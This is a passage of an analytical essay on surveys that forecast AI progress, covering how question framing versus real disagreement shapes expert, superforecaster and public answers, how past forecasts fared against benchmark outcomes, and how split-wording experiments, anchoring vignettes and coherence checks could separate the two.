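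Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also makes the method count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy, though probably not much. Economists' median growth forecasts for those two scenarios were 2.0 and 2.6 per cent, so someone who moved 40 percentage points of probability from moderate to slow would lower their overall forecast by about 0.24 points. By comparison, the economists' disagreement within scenarios had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points.

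Two people may imagine different AI when they read the same scenario. One might take "rapid" to include excellent robots, while another might expect robots to lag far behind. Any resulting difference in their growth forecasts would look like a dispute about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect was limited, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions imagined faster cognitive progress and slower robotics. They also say their sample may lack the people in industry with the most extreme expectations. Cunningham could therefore be right about the wider public debate even if he is wrong about these respondents.

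### Answers that contradict one another

The decomposition leaves out people whose answers contradicted each other, and many more of them came from the public than from the other groups. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance and expects growth of 6 per cent if it happens and 2.5 per cent overall. They must then expect about 1.6 per cent if it doesn't. The gap between 6 and 1.6 alone gives their overall forecast a standard deviation of at least 1.75 points. But if they also see a 10 per cent chance of growth below 1.5 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of growth above 3.5 per cent, their standard deviation is only about 0.8 points. The variance left over for the other scenarios would have to be negative, which is impossible.

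| Share of forecasts dropped | Growth to 2030 | Labour force in 2050 | Range across all ten forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 7% | 8% | 6 to 16% |
| AI experts | 22% | 24% | 10 to 30% |
| Superforecasters | 17% | 5% | 0 to 17% |
| General public | 38% | 42% | 22 to 42% |

(The text of the paper gives a range of 11 to 21 per cent for economists, which doesn't match its own table.)

A forecast could be dropped even when the respondent had made no mistake, because Karger and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, and a curve of the wrong shape could make consistent answers look contradictory. The team emailed economists, AI experts and superforecasters about suspicious answers, and offered an extra $50 to those who spent a long time reviewing them. It did not contact the public, who therefore had less chance to correct their answers.

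The public also did worse on a simpler test. A person's overall forecast should fall between their lowest and highest forecasts for the three scenarios, so someone who expects growth of at least 3 per cent in every scenario should not expect 2.5 per cent overall. After the team removed answers that failed, 64 of the 69 economists but only 261 of the 401 members of the public remained in its main growth results. The medians hardly changed, with the public's median forecast of growth to 2030 under rapid progress, for example, falling from 3.8 to 3.5 per cent.

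These exclusions applied to the economic forecasts, while the public's average of 18 per cent for the rapid scenario still includes all 401 people. That average also deserves caution because many people may have chosen their scenario probabilities without connecting them to their other forecasts. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability expected growth of 3.0 per cent in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5 per cent among the rest, which fits their view that rapid progress would raise growth. Members of the public who gave it an above-median probability expected lower growth than the rest, at 2.5 per cent compared with 3.2 per cent, even though both halves of the public also thought rapid progress would raise growth. Other differences between the two halves could also explain this result.

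### Uncertainty and disagreement in LEAP

In LEAP, individual uncertainty made up 49 per cent of the variation in forecasts among experts and 37 per cent among the public. Its share was much larger in the EEAI survey's forecasts of growth to 2030, at 84 per cent among economists and 82 per cent among the public. In both surveys, the rest of the variation came from disagreement between people.

What the surveys ask about probably explains much of the contrast. Every EEAI respondent saw a chart of past US growth, which would have brought their central forecasts closer together, whereas many of LEAP's questions concern things with little history. How much respondents appear to disagree can therefore depend on which quantity a survey asks about and what it shows them first.

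The public's larger share of disagreement in LEAP might also come from the format, because a person's low, middle and high estimates can influence one another and narrow their range. If experts had given the same middle estimates but ranges one-fifth narrower, the variance from their uncertainty would have fallen to 64 per cent (0.8²) of its original value. Its share of the total variance would have dropped from 49 to 38 per cent, almost exactly the public's figure. A fairly small difference in how the groups use ranges could therefore make the public look more divided than experts when it isn't.

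These methods share a weakness, because each part of a decomposition is itself an answer that may depend on how a question was worded. The EEAI calculation uses forecasts of a panel's most common choice, and *Introducing LEAP* reports a predicted vote share. If the three-option format raised only the public's answers, the increase would appear in a decomposition as disagreement about AI, however finely the answers were split.

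## Checking the groups' forecasts against outcomes

Every group answered the same wording, so a question's outcome can show whose forecast was closer to the truth, which comparing the forecasts alone can't. By late 2026, some XPT and LEAP questions had outcomes or nearly did, and the forecasts about AI had mostly been too low.

An outcome shows how far off a forecast was, but not why:

forecast − outcome = (belief − outcome) + framing effect

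Suppose two groups each give an event a 5 per cent chance, and it happens. The first group believed 5 per cent, but the second believed 20 per cent and gave a lower answer because of the question's format. Their forecasts have the same error, although the second group's belief was more accurate.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. On ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems' forecasts with people's, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the AI model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

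The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that people can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event is 30 per cent likely and reports a probability of p, then:

expected score = 0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p²

She can expect 0.21 if she reports 30 per cent, and 0.25 if she reports either 10 or 50.

The outcome in 2030 will not settle whether experts or the public better estimated the chance of rapid AI progress, because their forecasts were so close. In the EEAI survey, the average expert gave the rapid scenario about 15 per cent and the average member of the public 18. If progress turns out to be rapid, those forecasts will get Brier scores of 0.72 and 0.67, where lower is better. If it doesn't, they will get 0.02 and 0.03. Even if 15 per cent is exactly right, its score should be only 0.0009 better on average, and telling the two forecasts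 apart with 95 per cent confidence would take about 2,000 independent questions of the same kind. Outcomes are more useful where the groups were far apart, or where all of them missed in the same direction.

### What the 2022 forecasts got wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes, including four about AI benchmarks or competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group gave to what happened.

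| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (maths contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

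Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The four results are not independent, since the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them, and a forecaster who misjudged that trend would have missed on every question. Multiplying the probabilities, which gives a chance of 1 in 500 for the experts and about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, would therefore exaggerate how wrong both groups were.

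Across all 38 questions the superforecasters had no such disadvantage, partly because they were more accurate than the experts on climate technology. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better record on AI may partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress in their own fields, as well as their knowledge.

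A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the 50th and 3rd percentiles. This is a good reason to give the public's forecasts less weight in general, but it doesn't show that the public is wrong about any particular question.

The individual forecasters were also less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

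Experts seem to have learned from earlier surprises. In 2021, machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and the first year's actual scores fell in the far tail of the forecasters' predictions. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he scored a second round of forecasts, including some from XPT participants, against results from June 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that by then machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated progress.

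### Whether accuracy shows whom to trust

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between XPT participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the main risks by 2100, including the risk from AI. The most accurate forecasters therefore had no shared view of the long-run future that would deserve extra weight. A weak link could still exist, because 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill and noise pushes a correlation towards zero. The comparison also concerns catastrophe rather than AI's abilities in 2030.

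Superforecasters' advantage has also been measured over fairly short periods. A 2015 study described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days ahead. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) tested longer-range forecasts of changes in national borders and in which countries have nuclear weapons. Unlike AI, these subjects change slowly and have known causes, and the researchers chose them for those reasons, to give forecasters "a sporting chance".

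### LEAP's questions so far

LEAP's forecasts are more recent, but several can already be compared with results. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the forecasts with results for some of the questions he had answered as a panelist, and the Forecasting Research Institute has done the same for others.

| Question | Median forecasts | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
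| FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | 75% (experts) and 50% (public) for 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% in September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030 (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
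| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters), 2033 (public) | Rough parity in July 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% by 2040 (experts) | Claimed in September 2026, not confirmed |

The FrontierMath scores need careful comparison because the problems have changed. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), from Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all the problems. An AI can't do well on a problem whose answer key is wrong, so the score of 94 per cent probably comes from the corrected set and may not be comparable with the 19 per cent that LEAP's participants saw as a starting level. The score of 40 per cent came before the correction, however, and already exceeded the 32 per cent that Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel,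 had forecast for the end of 2026.

The programming result is less solid than the Forecasting Research Institute suggests when it says that it shows the median expert "substantially underestimating" progress. As a reader pointed out under the institute's post, the set had only 15 problems, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different ones. A model that could solve 20 per cent of such problems in the long run would still solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. The experts' forecast for 2026 was still too low, because the question is about the best score on any set and can't now resolve below 33 per cent.

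On METR's measure, the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model passed the public's median with more than seven months of the year left, but was 18 minutes short of the experts' median and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters'. Todd wrote in October that his own forecast of 6 hours seemed on track, so all three medians were probably too low. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version includes much longer and more open-ended tasks.

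The estimated time horizon also depends on the statistical method. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and got different estimates of the 50 per cent horizon after allowing for this. The choice of tasks and method could decide whose forecast was right if the final figure for 2026 were close to 3.5 hours, but it would matter much less if the figure were 6 hours.

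LEAP's question about AI at work shows how a forecast can miss because the survey gave people a wrong starting figure. According to Todd, most panelists expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7 per cent. Participants were shown a starting level of 2 per cent, which has since been revised to about 4. If the 5.7 per cent belongs to the revised series, AI use rose by about 1.7 percentage points, close to the 2 points the panel expected. The panel would then have underestimated the result only because its starting figure was too low.

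### The Navier–Stokes claim

The mathematics question is the hardest to settle. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof by an internal AI system that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, poses the problem in four versions. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI says its system proved the two that amount to a disproof.

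International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified OpenAI's proof and that the Clay institute had not accepted it. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) omits this caveat. In late October, Todd said the result had still not been formally validated and that validation could take several years. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. An ordinary mistake is therefore unlikely, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the institute's problem.

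If the proof stands, the event will have happened 14 years before LEAP's last deadline. The experts' 60 per cent for 2040 would score 0.16, which is fairly good, but forecasts for nearer dates, such as Todd's 7 per cent by December 2027, would score badly. Todd adds that the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 did not expect AI to solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. The result would do little to show which of LEAP's groups forecast better, because the public and the experts gave it much the same probability.

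### What payment for accuracy can fix

Proper scoring affects people's answers only if they care about their score. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the XPT's organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates.

Such payments should reduce errors that come from lack of effort. A person who writes "50 per cent" to mean "no idea" about an event that is really 10 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.25, which is worse than the 0.09 they could expect from answering 10 per cent. Payments also discourage people from exaggerating to make a point. They do much less to reduce errors that people don't notice, such as a tendency towards equal shares or a misreading of the question. They also give people little reason to work hard on very small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, someone who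 gave it a 1 in 100 chance scores 0.0001 and someone who gave it 1 in 10,000 scores almost exactly zero, even though the two forecasts differ by a factor of 100.

If only the top few forecasters win a prize, a bold forecast may give them a better chance of winning than an honest one, even under a proper scoring rule. Forecasters also learn to predict the measure rather than what it is supposed to measure. Superforecasters gave the earliest date for AI beating them on the ForecastBench leaderboard, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of them doubted this would mean much. One wrote that if enough AI systems took the test, one of the systems would eventually pass by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in this reading, but the quoted explanations support it.

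Nobody could collect a prize for correctly forecasting human extinction, and few people will wait until 2100 to be paid for other long-term forecasts. *Improving judgments of existential risk* calls for tournaments that keep scoring short-term accuracy while trying out new methods for long-term questions. One is reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting the forecast of another group of skilled forecasters. The organisers can pay as soon as both groups have answered, whereas intersubjective resolution has to wait for a panel's later verdict. If each group expects the other to try hard to find the truth, its best prediction of the other's median is its own best estimate.

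That reasoning fails when people expect the other group to be biased. Suppose a forecaster believes that transformative AI has a 10 per cent chance by 2030, but expects the wording to push the other group's median up to 15 per cent. She earns more by answering 15. Reciprocal scoring therefore rewards her for reproducing the framing effect, even if she has noticed it and would otherwise have resisted it. It can also hide disagreement. If experts and superforecasters are paid to predict each other, each group will move its answers towards what it thinks the other believes. A published figure, such as the LEAP results printed in the EEAI survey, would give both groups an obvious number to settle on. The answers are useful for comparing groups only if each person is also asked separately what they believe.

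### From benchmarks to transformative AI

All the groups underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks, and there is good reason to suspect that their forecasts for 2030 are also too low. The errors from 2021 to 2026 were consistently underestimates, and they weren't limited to benchmarks. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd also identifies mistakes of his own that would affect forecasts for 2030. He had assumed that progress might slow again after speeding up in 2024, and he had not fully appreciated that on a steady curve a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20.

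Progress may also be speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), an Argentine press article, reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up. The finding matters for the rapid scenario because that scenario depends on automated research.

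However, most of the misses concern tasks that a computer can grade. METR warned that its estimate for Anthropic relies on such tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also asked AI models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI uses AI internally. He found that the length of real research tasks AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied.

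Forecasters have also been right about the economy so far. Todd says that he and most others expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and it hasn't. On the XPT's climate questions, the same people who underestimated AI overestimated other technologies, so they didn't generally expect too little change.

The strength of the inference depends on how much more likely these misses are in a world heading for rapid progress than in any other:

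new odds = old odds × (chance of such misses if rapid ÷ chance of such misses if not rapid)

If the misses are twice as likely in a world heading for rapid progress as in one that is not, a 15 per cent probability of rapid progress rises to 26 per cent. If they are only 1.2 times as likely, it rises to between 17 and 18 per cent. A ratio much above 2 is hard to defend, because very high benchmark scores in 2026 also fit the moderate scenario well. For proxies that require an economic transformation, the ratio should be closer to 1. The benchmark record is therefore a reason to raise the groups' forecasts of what AI will be able to do by 2030, but only a weak reason to raise their forecasts of how much it will have changed society.

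Correcting each group's forecasts by the size of its past errors would also be a mistake. Superforecasters did worst on AI in 2022, so this method might raise their forecasts most, even though they may already have fixed the error. By spring 2026, they expected AI to manage day-long software tasks two years sooner than experts did.

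## Designs that could separate framing from disagreement, and their limits

Outcomes can show which group forecast AI better, but not how much of the gap between groups came from question wording. An experiment could measure that by randomly splitting each group between two wordings of the same question. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on transformative AI by 2030, and the existing panels are too small to detect effects of the size that matter. Survey research methods could help by showing how people understood the question.

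### Splitting every group between two wordings

In the simplest version, a random half of each group answers wording 1 and the other half answers wording 2. The number to estimate is the interaction between group and wording, which is how much the effect of the wording differs between two groups. For the public and experts:

interaction = (public's mean with wording 2 − public's mean with wording 1) − (experts' mean with wording 2 − experts' mean with wording 1)

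The numbers in this table are invented.

| Mean probability of rapid progress by 2030 | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 15% | 17% | 2 points |
| Public | 18% | 26% | 8 points |
| Gap between public and experts | 3 points | 9 points | 6 points |

The interaction is 6 points, whether an analyst subtracts one group's wording effect from the other's (8 − 2) or one wording's gap from the other's (9 − 3). A regression gives the same number along with its standard error:

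answer = a + b × public + c × wording 2 + d × public × wording 2

"Public" is 1 for members of the public and 0 for experts, and "wording 2" is 1 for people who received that wording and 0 for everyone else. In the example, a is 15, b is 3, c is 2 and d (the interaction) is 6.

The experiment can't show which gap, if either, is right. Even an interaction of zero wouldn't prove that framing doesn't contribute to the gap, because both wordings could share a feature that affects the public more. For example, if both ask people to divide 100 per cent among three scenarios, that format could pull the public more strongly towards equal shares, and the experiment wouldn't detect it.

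The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. If a wording doubles everyone's odds, someone who would have said 5 per cent says 9.5, and someone who would have said 20 says 33.3. Two groups starting there would show an interaction of almost 9 percentage points, although everyone's odds changed by the same factor. Percentage points are the right scale for measuring how much wording changes a reported gap, while odds are better for testing whether one group is more easily influenced.

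The closest existing study, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about whether AI systems will have subjective experience. Each person answered in either the fixed-year or the fixed-probability format. Overall, answers did not differ significantly between the two groups or between the two formats. But comparing the formats across everyone can't show whether format affected researchers and the public differently, and there is a hint of such a difference in the answers about the end of the century.

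When asked for the probability by 2100, the median researcher said 70 per cent and the median member of the public said 60. When asked for the year in which the probability reaches 90 per cent, the median researcher said 2100 and the median member of the public said 2075. The format therefore changes which group looks more confident, probably because people who gave dates could not answer "never". The public's median probability for "never" was 25 per cent, compared with 10 among researchers, so removing the option probably distorted the public's answers more. The evidence is weak, because the groups' mean probabilities for 2100 were less than 4 points apart, which could easily be due to chance.

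### How many people the experiment needs

With four sets of answers, the standard error of the interaction is:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + 1/n₄)

Each n is the number of people in one half of one group. LEAP's February 2026 wave had 55 superforecasters and 231 experts, which makes halves of about 27.5 and 115.5. With a standard deviation of 15 points, roughly what LEAP's answers suggest, the standard error is:

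15 × √(2/27.5 + 2/115.5) = 4.5 points

Researchers usually want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (80 per cent power). At the usual 5 per cent significance level, this requires an effect about 2.8 times the standard error, or 12.6 points. But the medians of experts and superforecasters for the rapid scenario were equal in the EEAI survey and 5 points apart in LEAP. An interaction of 5 points could account for the whole LEAP gap, and the experiment would have only about a one in five chance of detecting it. Any statistically significant estimate would be at least 8.8 points, which would greatly exaggerate a 5-point effect.

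| Groups compared | Number of people | Standard deviation | Standard error of interaction | Smallest effect found with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and superforecasters, EEAI | 121 and 38 | 15 | 5.6 | 15.6 points |
| Experts and superforecasters, LEAP | 231 and 55 | 15 | 4.5 | 12.6 points |
| Experts and public, LEAP | 231 and 706 | 15 | 2.3 | 6.4 points |
| AI researchers and public, subjective experience | 582 and 825 | 32 | 3.5 | 9.7 points |

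The last row is based on the spread of the answers about 2034 in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, assuming that half of each group received each format. Those answers varied so much that even 1,407 people would be too few to detect a 5-point interaction reliably.

Recruiting more experts would help LEAP very little. Detecting an interaction of 5 points with 80 per cent power would take about 280 superforecasters even with an unlimited number of experts, and LEAP began with 60 superforecasters. Adjusting for people's earlier forecasts would be easier. If an earlier answer has a correlation of 0.7 with the new one, the adjustment reduces the unexplained standard deviation from 15 points to about 10.7, and the smallest detectable effect from 12.6 points to 9.0. LEAP already has earlier forecasts from most of its participants, so this would require only further analysis.

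### Asking each person both versions

Precision improves much more if everyone answers both wordings, because the analyst can then compare each person with themselves. If r is the correlation between a person's two answers, the standard error for LEAP's experts and superforecasters becomes:

15 × √(2 × (1 − r)) × √(1/55 + 1/231)

| Correlation between the two answers | Standard error | Smallest effect found with 80% power |
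|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 8.9 points |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 6.3 points |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 points |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.8 points |

With a correlation of 0.8 or more, LEAP could detect an interaction smaller than its 5-point gap. But the correlation may be high because people who remember writing 15 per cent on the previous page write 15 again, either to save effort or to avoid looking inconsistent. Their answers would then show no framing effect, even if they would have given a different forecast after seeing only the second wording.

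When the same people answer both versions of a question, memory can also make wording appear to affect two groups differently when it doesn't. Suppose a wording would raise both the public's and the superforecasters' answers by 8 points. If a quarter of the public and three-quarters of the superforecasters repeat their first answer, the measured effects are 6 and 2 points. Superforecasters would look much less susceptible to wording only because more of them repeated themselves. Most surveys ask only one version, so the relevant effect is the one on people who haven't seen the other.

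LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it could reduce memory effects by asking the two versions a month or more apart. Half of each group would answer wording 1 first and the other half wording 2. Any news about AI between the surveys would affect both halves, so it would cancel out when the analyst averages the two orders. The first month's answers alone would also form an ordinary split experiment, free of memory effects. However, some people would drop out before the second survey, and a longer gap would lower the correlation between each person's two answers, making the design less efficient.

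### Finding out how people read the question

Two people can give the same answer to the same question and mean different things by it. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) describe an example from the economist Amartya Sen in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. People in Kerala live longer than people in any other Indian state, yet they report by far the most illness. Anyone who took the reports at face value would conclude that Kerala is the least healthy state.

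King and colleagues' solution is the anchoring vignette. Respondents rate their own situation and then, on the same scale, those of several imaginary people. To measure how much say people have in government, the team wrote five vignettes about people without clean drinking water. One supports an opposition candidate who is about to win, while another cannot vote and suffers in silence. All respondents rate the same imaginary people, so differences in the ratings of them should show how differently respondents use the scale.

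The analyst then replaces each raw answer with the person's position relative to the vignettes. Someone who rates their own say below that of the worst-off character gets a 1, someone who rates it equal gets a 2, and so on up to 11 for someone above all five. King and colleagues tried this with 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, where voters had recently removed the ruling party. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans. After the correction, the order reversed, and 40 per cent of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of the man who suffers in silence.

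No survey of AI timelines seems to have used vignettes, but they would suit the rapid scenario. A survey could describe an imaginary 2030 in which AI outperforms every freelance programmer but household robots can't fix a leaking pipe, and ask which scenario fits best. The answers would show whether the public and experts classify the same world differently. Suppose both groups give that uneven world a 10 per cent chance and a world that matches the whole rapid description another 10 per cent. If the public calls the uneven world "rapid" and experts call it "moderate", the public will report a 20 per cent chance of the rapid scenario and experts 10 per cent, although they expect the same future.

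Having LEAP's panel judge a few imaginary worlds today would also help with its vote-share question, because the answers could replace some of the assumptions an analyst needs to turn a predicted vote share into a belief.

Anchoring vignettes depend on two assumptions. Everyone must understand a vignette in the same way, which King and colleagues call vignette equivalence, and people must judge it by the same standards as their own case, which they call response consistency. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* reports that both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries, using data on people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. Experts and the public in one country may be more alike, but the assumptions would still need testing.

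It is hard to satisfy both at once. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* explains that a detailed description helps patients picture the same imaginary person, but can also make that person seem less like them, so that they judge by different standards. An AI survey would have a similar problem. A detailed vignette fixes what the robots can do, while a respondent's own picture of 2030 is vague, and people may be stricter with the detailed version. Vignettes also take time to read, and LEAP's scenario question is already long. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, tried pictures to reduce reading time, but "AI that runs a film studio as well as a very good chief executive" would be hard to draw.

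Tests of measurement invariance look for the same problem in answers that researchers already have. They are common in educational testing, where a question is suspect if equally able students from two groups have different chances of getting it right. For AI, the equivalent of ability would be a person's general expectation of progress, which an analyst could estimate from all of LEAP's questions together:

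answer to a question = baseline + weight × general expectation + error

If the baseline and weight are the same for both groups, a gap in their average answers reflects a gap in their expectations. If the public has a higher baseline on one question, its members give higher answers to that question than experts with the same general expectation. LEAP's results for the rapid scenario look like this second case, because the public gave slightly higher answers than the experts despite expecting less progress on most other questions.

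A formal test could confirm the pattern but not explain it, because the public might have read the scenario question differently or might actually hold a distinct view about AI in 2030. King and colleagues also point out that judging each question by the others is circular, because it assumes the others are sound. That assumption may not hold in LEAP, where many of the other questions show a current figure that could hold the public's answers down. With about 60 superforecasters, the baselines for that group would also be very imprecise.

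Cognitive interviews are simpler. An interviewer asks a few people to think aloud while they answer, or to explain the question in their own words. A dozen such interviews could well have uncovered the confusion over LEAP's vote-share question. But they can't show how common a misreading is, and they can make a flawed question seem to work. *Challenges and lessons learned* reports that a small set of interviews indicated its vignettes mostly worked, but that doubts arose later about the method's reliability in the study.

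Researchers can give every respondent a comprehension check. LEAP, for example, could include the question, "If you expect 30 out of 100 panelists to choose 'rapid', what number should you enter?" The EEAI survey included a quiz, but questions such as which type of service robot sold best in 2023 test knowledge of AI rather than understanding of the forecasting task.

Dropping everyone who fails the comprehension check would be a mistake in a wording experiment. If 90 per cent pass with one wording and only 60 per cent with the other, the remaining groups are no longer comparable, because the group given the harder wording has lost more of the people who struggle with numbers. It is safer to explain the question again to people who fail and keep them in the sample.

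### Checking answers against one another

Coherence checks have been used on AI forecasts more than any of the other supplements. The EEAI team flagged contradictory answers, but also flagged people who expected AI to push an outcome in the opposite direction from more than 85 per cent of the sample. Holding an unusual opinion isn't a contradiction, and flagging it could nudge dissenters towards the majority, even though the team told them they didn't have to change anything.

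These checks compared answers to different questions, but a survey could also compare a person's answers to the same question in two formats. For example, someone who gives AGI a 20 per cent chance by 2030 but says the chance will not reach 10 per cent until 2035 has contradicted themselves. The survey could show people both answers and ask which one they stand by. If most experts kept the fixed-year answer, that would be some reason to trust that format more, and a split experiment can't provide this evidence. The survey should ask this after all the wording comparisons, because being asked teaches people to make their answers match.

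titotal's proposal to ask about beliefs and the panel separately would allow a related check. Participants would give their own probability for each scenario, the chance that the panel will choose it most often, and the share of panelists who would agree with them if it came true. The panelist in the earlier vote-share example, who gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, should predict a share of 28 per cent. If she predicts 20 instead, she has probably stated her own belief again. The full set of questions would therefore show who had confused them.

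Other surveys have asked people for both their own forecasts and their guesses about other people's. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts about computers capable of subjective experience. On one question, the experts on AI research and policy guessed their group's median would be 32 per cent, but it was 50. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, researchers and the public both tended to think other people expected earlier dates than those people did, although each group judged its own median accurately in the fixed-probability format. People can evidently misjudge even their close colleagues, so guessing what someone believes is a poor substitute for asking them.

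### What randomising the wording can't settle

No wording is neutral, so the experiment can measure the difference between two wordings but not what the experts think independently of wording. In the invented example, the experts' average is 2 points higher with wording 2 than with wording 1, which can equally be described as wording 2 raising the average or wording 1 lowering it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, so past accuracy can't easily settle the matter either. Researchers could test both formats on AI questions that will have answers within months and see which produces more accurate forecasts. The results would be useful evidence, but a format that improves forecasts of next year's benchmark scores might not improve forecasts of a society-wide change.

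People who had no probability in mind before the survey form one from whatever the question brings to mind. An experiment can show how their answers depend on the question, but it can't recover a true gap between the groups that is independent of how they were asked.

It is hard to tell which respondents make up a forecast only when asked. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the median AI researcher was 51 per cent confident in their forecasts and the median member of the public 52 per cent, so asking people how sure they feel would not separate the two groups. Asking the same question again after a month would be more informative. Large changes would suggest that people were making up a new answer each time, though steady answers could mean that they remembered their first one.

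A new question format can also accidentally change the event being forecast. In a comment under titotal's post, Bouchard predicts that most experts would call the slow scenario's abilities unlikely by 2030 if they saw that scenario alone. A survey could easily test this, but the difference between the two formats would not be purely a framing effect. A person who expects AI to stagnate could consistently answer no to "Will AI have these abilities?" and still choose "slow" as the best match of the three scenarios. Reversing the order of the scenarios, asking for odds instead of percentages, or hiding the earlier LEAP results would be cleaner tests because they leave the event unchanged.

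Randomising the wording would not correct for differences in who joins each group. Caviola and Saad's experts gave digital minds a median probability of 20 per cent by 2030. The AI researchers in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* gave a median of 10 per cent by that year when they answered with dates. When they answered for fixed years, their medians were 1 per cent for 2024 and 25 per cent for 2034. Interpolating between these suggests about 15 per cent for 2030, so half of the 10-point gap may come from the format. Selection probably explains some of the remaining 5 points, since Caviola and Saad warn that their sample may contain too many people who think digital minds are likely or important.

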